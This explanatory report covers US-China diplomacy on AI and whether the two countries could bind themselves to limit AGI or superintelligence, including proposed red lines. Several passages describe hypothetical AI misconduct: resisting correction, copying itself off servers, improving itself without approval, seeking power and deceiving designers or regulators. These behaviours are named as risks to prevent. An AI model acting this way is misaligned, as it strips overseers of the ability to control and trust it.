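# Can the United States and China reach a binding agreement to limit AGI or superintelligence?

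## What the two governments have agreed so far

Since 2023, the leaders of the United States and China have discussed the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at five meetings. As of early December 2026, they have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has agreed to limit how capable an AI system its companies or armed forces may build.

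Scientists, former officials and campaigners want the two countries to go much further than their existing agreements and bind themselves not to build AI that humans could not control.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, either because it resists them or because they no longer understand what it is doing. Proposals for a US-China limit are mostly meant to prevent loss of control, on the assumption that superintelligence is its most likely cause.

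Since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so in White House documents the term includes ordinary chatbots. President Donald Trump introduced it after writing on social media that he disliked the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. Some news reports add to the confusion by writing the term as one word. A headline about a US-China "superintelligence dialogue" therefore refers to talks about all kinds of AI.

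### Four grades of commitment

Talks are the weakest grade of commitment. Officials meet, exchange views and owe each other nothing afterwards, except perhaps another meeting.

In a political statement, governments declare how they intend to behave. A government that then acts otherwise loses credibility but violates no law. China, the United States and the three other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty made such a statement in January 2022, affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

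In parallel restraint, each state chooses to limit itself and expects the other to do the same. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that his country would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and either could have reversed his decision.

A binding treaty with verification obliges both states under international law and gives each a way to check that the other is complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other country destroy its missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, binds its members but has no inspection system.

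US law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. Under the Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, which means 67 votes if all 100 are present. An executive agreement does not need that vote. A president can conclude one alone if the subject falls within the president's own constitutional powers, or Congress can authorise one through ordinary legislation. Both forms bind the United States equally under international law.

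A president who wanted to limit AI by executive agreement would face at least two difficulties. First, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids the executive to accept militarily significant limits on US armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with the approval of Congress, so Richard Nixon sent the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles to both houses. It is unclear whether a cap on AI development counts as a limit on armaments. Second, private companies build most of the systems the agreement would limit. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty obligation does not automatically become law that domestic courts can enforce, so a signature would probably not stop an American company from training a model until Congress passed a statute.

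Ratification does not make a commitment permanent. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew it from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote.

### Under Biden: Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first put AI on the official agenda at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House readout, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. They did not set a date or agenda for those talks.

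The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules. But both sides described it as constructive and signalled interest in continuing.

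No second round followed under Biden. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they urge both governments to send delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. They want the new dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation, which would keep it at the lowest of the four grades.

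In a political statement at Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China to match it. The Lima statement does not define human control or provide any way to verify it. It also leaves each side free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and planning, all of which shape what a leader believes when making the decision. The statement covers only one narrow use of AI and does not restrict what either country develops.

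### Under Trump: from Beijing to Washington

Shortly after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed to almost the same thing at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took charge of the subject on the American side, said that month that he did not think the discussions would happen if China led the technology race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also spoke of writing American practices and values into the rules and then taking them to the world, though Beijing is unlikely to describe the discussions that way.

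The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, although Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had previewed it as the first official US-China discussion devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. On 20 September, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names He and Bessent as the two leads. The officials in charge of AI risk are therefore also in charge of tariffs, which gives AI risk senior attention but also ties it to how the trade talks go.

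Xi then came to Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two texts match closely on AI. Both record a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

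The differences are small but telling:

- **The name.** The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In the Chinese text it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- **The date.** The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese ministry "in November 2026".
- **The vocabulary.** The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text records no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

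The United States and China have published different accounts of whether they agreed on the most basic term. They can continue a dialogue even if each calls it something different, but a treaty would need a single text whose key terms mean the same thing to both.

The Chinese list also includes a tariff arrangement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Outside its eight points, it records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's new stability last. That is a fair reading, though everything agreed in Washington is still limited to talking and notifying. Trump said at the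 time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another ChinaTechNews.com report.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed. The United States proposed it at the Manhattan talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal as a plan for each side to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. China did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal, but it had accepted by the end of the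 week.

Bessent gave the fullest public account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. As *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

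Most working details remain unsettled, at least in public. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

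Staffing is difficult because it is unclear who is responsible for what. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. It sees a similar problem in China, though the structure there is different. An American official who learned of a dangerous incident at a company might not know whose job it was to contact the Chinese government.

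Deciding which events should trigger a warning is harder still. The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war is a closer comparison for the channel than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which commentators have cited. The 1971 agreement was binding, and it named the events that required a warning, such as an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no published list of this kind, so each government can currently decide for itself whether to report a cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, or a model that copied itself out of a company's servers. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that exposed a weakness in its own systems or revealed how advanced they were.

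A communication channel between the two governments does not guarantee that either will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The main result on AI, as Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

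On this account, the Shenzhen statement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military action in general. It is a political statement, and Bessent has described its scope in different ways. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a target, while the last would allow machines to run a whole campaign once a human had ordered it to start. Without an agreed text, there is no way to tell which version Xi accepted. Even the broadest would not limit what AI either country develops.

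On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI did not affect the military understanding. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

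It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. EconoTimes still listed it as upcoming on 17 November, and Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen were about the leaders' own meeting. No public account of a separate session appears to have been published by 5 December. Officials may have met privately or held the talks as part of the summit, but the September conversation in Manhattan is the only session on record so far.

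The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a guide produced with the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, lists support for "super intelligence and digital innovation" under one of three themes. The guide is not an official agenda, and the phrase suggests promoting the technology more than restraining it. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's formal business and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. AsiaOne expects that meeting to cover the tariff cuts and the trade truce.

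## Why each government might agree or refuse

Whether a government should accept a limit on AI depends on how likely an unrestrained race is to end in disaster, how much the winner would gain, and whether the other side would keep its word. People who argue about a US-China agreement disagree on all three, often without saying which one they dispute. A simple invented example helps separate these disagreements.

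### A two-player example

Suppose that each country either restrains itself or races to build superintelligence. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both of them 20 points. If there is no catastrophe, the payoffs are as follows:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3 each | US 0, China 5 |
| US races | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

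If China restrains itself, the United States can do the same and get 3 for certain. If it races instead, it gets 5 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, an average of 5 − 25p. Racing alone is therefore better only if 5 − 25p > 3, or p is below 8%. When p is below 8%, each country is tempted to race even if it knows the other will not. Above 8%, neither gains by racing alone, so joint restraint is stable.

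Mutual restraint is stable only while each government trusts the other to hold back. If China is going to race anyway, the United States faces the risk of catastrophe either way and does better by racing too. Its expected payoff is 1 − 21p if it races and −20p if it holds back, where p is the chance of catastrophe. If p is 10%, restraint makes sense for the United States only if it is at least 64% sure that China will also hold back. If p is 20%, it needs to be only 21% sure.

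The prize matters as well. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 5, the cut-off would rise from 8% to about 23%.

The numbers are arbitrary, and nobody knows the real value of p. The example also treats p as fixed, although some people believe that a country with a comfortable lead could reduce it.

### Kissinger and Allison: rivals can limit themselves

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the danger justified immediate talks. They drew mainly on nuclear diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union competed by every means short of war, yet they found common interests. Neither wanted other states or terrorists to get the bomb, so they built the non-proliferation system and told each other how they secured their own weapons. They also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere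 to protect their own citizens from fallout. Some of this cooperation began while each was still trying to gain superiority.

Kissinger and Allison saw three important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, and they are likely to give national interests too little weight. AI is also digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. And it advances too fast for negotiations that take decades.

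In "The Path to AI Arms Control", published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the risks of AI in person, with advice from scientists of both countries. They expected formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to follow. They rejected a pause, abolition and control by a global body, because each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. No great power, they argued, had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Biden and Xi did discuss AI at Woodside a month later, but formal negotiations have not begun.

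Their history is better evidence for modest agreements than for a limit on superintelligence. By their account, nuclear constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and they thought AI development was much harder to observe.

### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument runs as follows:

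1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. It might even allow an attacker to destroy a rival's nuclear forces.
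2. China can compete. It can make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal American algorithms.
3. A treaty between close rivals would not hold. Governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand what it was worth. Cold War agreements in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a lead of a few months settles the contest, a cheat could gain everything.
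4. A large lead makes safety affordable. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a problem, while a country two months ahead could not.
5. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept non-proliferation and safety rules.

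Aschenbrenner does not think p is small. He thinks a lead would lower it, the prize is enormous, and trust is unattainable.

The last step of Aschenbrenner's argument is the weakest. He says the United States followed this path with nuclear weapons, but the history that Kissinger and Allison recount fits that claim poorly. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed an international authority that would own all atomic weapons. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when Moscow had a large arsenal and its own reasons to keep other countries from getting one. If China expected to lose, it might likewise try harder to catch up, or to sabotage the leader, as Aschenbrenner recognises.

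Much of what he predicted about China has happened, but the United States does not have the two-year lead he hoped for. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, estimated the American lead at eight months. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire also accused China of smuggling chips and of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If both figures are right, the United States is less than a year ahead despite a large advantage in hardware. McGuire blames loopholes that let Chinese companies buy American chips or rent them through the cloud.

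The US government has begun to treat leading models as strategic assets, as Aschenbrenner expected. In June 2026 it ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

### The hawks' case in 2026

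Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to five senior officials during the week of the Beijing summit. In the letter, published with *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he argued that the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, since such systems could improve themselves rapidly. He dismissed arms-control-style agreements, saying that China has broken earlier commitments and that compliance would be harder to monitor than with nuclear weapons. But he also wrote that it is unresolved whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control.

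Banks proposed a standard for what to discuss with Beijing. If a policy would serve American security even if China cheated, it is worth asking China to reciprocate. Testing models to keep them from helping terrorists build biological weapons would probably meet that standard. A ban on superintelligence would not meet it if Banks is right about the value of building superintelligence first, because a country that obeyed the ban alone would give up that advantage and still face the danger from another country's superintelligence.

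Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts and institutions would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. China also trails in leading models and the hardware to run them, so a slowdown that bound only the United States would help China catch up. They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and they want tighter controls on chips, software and talent instead. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* similarly argues that if nobody can detect violations, an agreement constrains only the side that honours it.

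The hawks disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it means to cheat. McGuire believes Beijing distrusts arms control and would be very unlikely to accept a meaningful limit. McGuire's reading fits the record better, since China has long refused substantive nuclear limits with the United States. It also weakens the claim that a treaty offer would be a trap, because a government that planned to cheat would have less reason to refuse.

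President Donald Trump has publicly sided with the hawks. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that whoever won AI would win (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). A week after Xi's state visit, Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

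Some members of Congress support a deal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use the most advanced models. They are asking for much more than the present dialogue, but the group is far short of the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs.

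### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

China's leaders now talk openly about losing control of AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically.

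Prominent Chinese scientists have been more explicit. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes several of them. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes.

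Some of these warnings come from people with access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that three months later he told a conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control. Chinese and Western scientists have also signed joint statements calling for red lines.

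Chinese officials have criticised the AI race. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and said China was ready to discuss robust rules under the United Nations. MIRI takes such statements as signs that China is willing to coordinate.

China has signaled that it is willing to coordinate on AI, but it does not offer to cap its own development in any of the official statements that MIRI collected. MIRI quotes Xi's demand that AI remain under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Beijing often uses such language about American technology restrictions. In the same speech, Xi praised open-source AI. Developers release open-source models for anyone to download and modify, so these models would be very hard to recall under a later agreement.

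It is also unclear what Xi means by control. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she does not think the speech proves that leaders worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful shift. She argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as those models approach the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

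Beijing responded coolly when American AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to Forlini. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will not take instructions from Washington on the pace of investment. But Paul Triolo, another consultant, said that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models.

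The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders see loss of control as a real risk and are prepared to regulate against it at home, but it does not show that they would accept a limit that left China permanently behind the United States.

### Sheehan: safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Each government sees AI as critical to its contest with the other, and each will make its most important decisions at home, for its own reasons. There is also no known way to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, so Sheehan cares less about whether the two countries follow the same rules than about whether both get better at building it safely.

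Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. American and Chinese officials would exchange information about new threats and about tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in Track II dialogues, where they don't speak for their governments. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better models, but Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary.

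Each side would also learn from the talks how seriously the other takes a risk. An American official cannot take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for a danger, but detailed discussion tends to reveal whether anyone has thought about it carefully. Without that contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is racing recklessly.

Sheehan insists that safety must not be traded for concessions on other issues. If China promised more safety work in return for looser American controls on chip exports, it would be doing the work as a concession. He thinks that such a complicated and changing problem needs people who actually want to solve it, and that the United States should leave the talks if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips.

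Sheehan's approach passes Banks's test, which helps explain why it could remain politically viable in Washington. As the two-player example shows, parallel action works for precautions that benefit a country whatever its rival does, but a country that gives up superintelligence needs to know that its rival has given it up too. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient and treats a binding agreement as a possible bonus. Better information about the other side could eventually provide some of the confidence such an agreement would require.

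### McGuire and the Brookings reply

McGuire wants constraints on both countries, but only after a campaign of "maximum pressure". He would close the loopholes in export controls and widen the American lead in AI from eight months to 18 or 24. If Beijing then saw American AI as a serious threat to its security and had little hope of catching up, it would have reason to accept limits in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. Fear of detection and reprisal would also make it more likely to comply. The alternatives, in his view, are to let China catch up and trust its goodwill, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed within a year by the Moscow hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

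In their reply for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander reject a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals of the US-China dialogue. They would consider red lines only after a gradual process had restored some trust. They also oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which they think export controls should do instead.

They quote McGuire's proposal for mutual constraints but omit his condition that maximum pressure must come first, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. All three want the present dialogue to stay narrow and exclude export controls, but they disagree about whether American pressure would eventually lead China to negotiate or destroy the little trust that remains.

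Another difficulty with McGuire's plan is that it asks the United States to accept limits when its lead is greatest, and so when it has the most to gain by continuing alone. He does not explain why a president who had won that lead would give up part of it.

### Is there a race to win?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as people assume when they describe AI development as a race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new general-purpose technologies widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented them. If AI follows this pattern, the prize for racing alone is smaller. In the two-player example, reducing that prize from 5 to 4 would lower the cut-off from 8% to about 4%.

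In a related 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, argued with Ding and Jenny Xiao that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones and that fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. The gap has since narrowed. Their point about regulation has held up better, since Sheehan finds that China has introduced the world's most detailed AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation.

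Ding's history is least reassuring if AI can automate research. A country whose AI systems rapidly designed better ones might gain an advantage before the technology spread through its economy. Aschenbrenner's case depends on this possibility, which has no precedent in earlier industrial revolutions.

### What the heads of the AI companies want

Leaders of three competing AI companies backed slower development in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September arguing that developers must pace the most advanced AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called it the right direction but said the details needed work. Altman also told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI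 safety. Hassabis reportedly endorsed the essay in general, without singling out a deal with China.

Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the potential for destruction but left each country with a deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage and could greatly improve safety.

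Amodei wrote that if China did not slow down too, democracies could not slow by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead, and he still opposes selling China advanced chips. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with a chip embargo can easily look like an offer to stay in second place. A University of Hong Kong professor quoted by Forlini called Amodei's essay "self-serving" and said that it came just as the American lead was shrinking. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and said that a refusal would expose their proposal as a bid for regulatory capture.

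### Public opinion

Americans are much warier of AI than Chinese respondents are. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 24,000 adults online in 32 countries for its *AI Monitor*. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. The question was also about everyday products, so it does not measure support in either country for a treaty limiting superintelligence.

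## What an agreement would forbid

A treaty to prevent loss of control needs a rule that an official or a company's lawyers could apply. Some proposals rely on red lines, which state what no AI system may do or be able to do. Others limit what goes into building a system, namely chips, research and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).

Red lines address the danger directly, but finding out whether a system has crossed one usually requires testing it after it is built. Inspectors can enforce a compute limit before the system exists, but the limit will also stop some harmless projects.

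### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the best-known list of red lines. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University, convened these meetings of Chinese and Western scientists in 2023. At the second meeting, in March 2024, participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five rules:

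| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | A system must not be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | A system must not act to increase its power and influence "unduly" |
| Weapons | A system must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | A system must not be capable of carrying out a seriously harmful cyberattack on its own |
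| Deception | A system must not be capable of consistently misleading its designers or regulators about the other four |

The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover abilities, so a system could breach them without ever using those abilities. That lets testers find a breach before any harm occurs. The rule on power seeking covers only conduct, and it depends on what counts as "unduly".

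The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. No signatory of the Beijing statement is listed there with a post at a leading American AI company, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next statement. None of the Beijing signatories could bind a government. The day after the discussions, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Neither China nor the United States has adopted the red lines.

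To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Each country would adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

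Restricting market access would put pressure on a small country that exports AI, but much less on the United States or China, since each has a huge domestic market and already restricts technology trade with the other. The audit would also examine a country's regulations, which may appear adequate even when a laboratory ignores them.

### A hard case: AI that writes its successor

Suppose an AI system writes most of the code for its successor while human engineers set the goals, review the work and start the training run. The Beijing signatories counted the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as a form of self-improvement, so the rule applies. But the engineers have approved the work and helped with it, so on an ordinary reading the company has not broken the rule.

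An AI that could have done the whole job without the engineers would breach the rule even under constant supervision, because the rule forbids the ability to improve without approval and assistance. To test for that ability, a regulator would have to put the system in a sealed environment, remove the engineers and see how much of the job it could do.

The signatories also left "approval" and "assistance" undefined. An engineer who checks every change approves the work in a much stronger sense than a manager who signs off on a year's budget. As AI does more of the work, a company's staff could keep approving it while understanding less and less of it. A treaty would need to specify who must approve what, and how much they must understand.

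A Chinese framework from July 2025, written by Concordia AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead lists "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" among the dangers for which it sets red lines and early warnings. The supervised project probably wouldn't count as uncontrolled, however capable the AI was. American and Chinese officials could therefore both endorse a ban on self-improvement and then disagree about whether the same laboratory had broken it. Even with better tests, politics would affect where countries place the lines, as Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

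### From Ditchley to London

The Beijing list defined the red lines that the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, had left undefined. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, published the text of the Ditchley statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down at once, along with every copy. That would be close to impossible for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

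IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposed that governments set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. The developer of a model above a threshold would need a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. National authorities would report incidents to one another and prepare joint emergency plans. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, which is the closest IDAIS has come to proposing a limit on development itself.

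Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed the statement, asked at the time whom people would call if models began to improve themselves, according to a *New York Times* article reposted by Portside. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to two years later is a partial answer. Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements when writing their policies (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024), but he did not name the policies.

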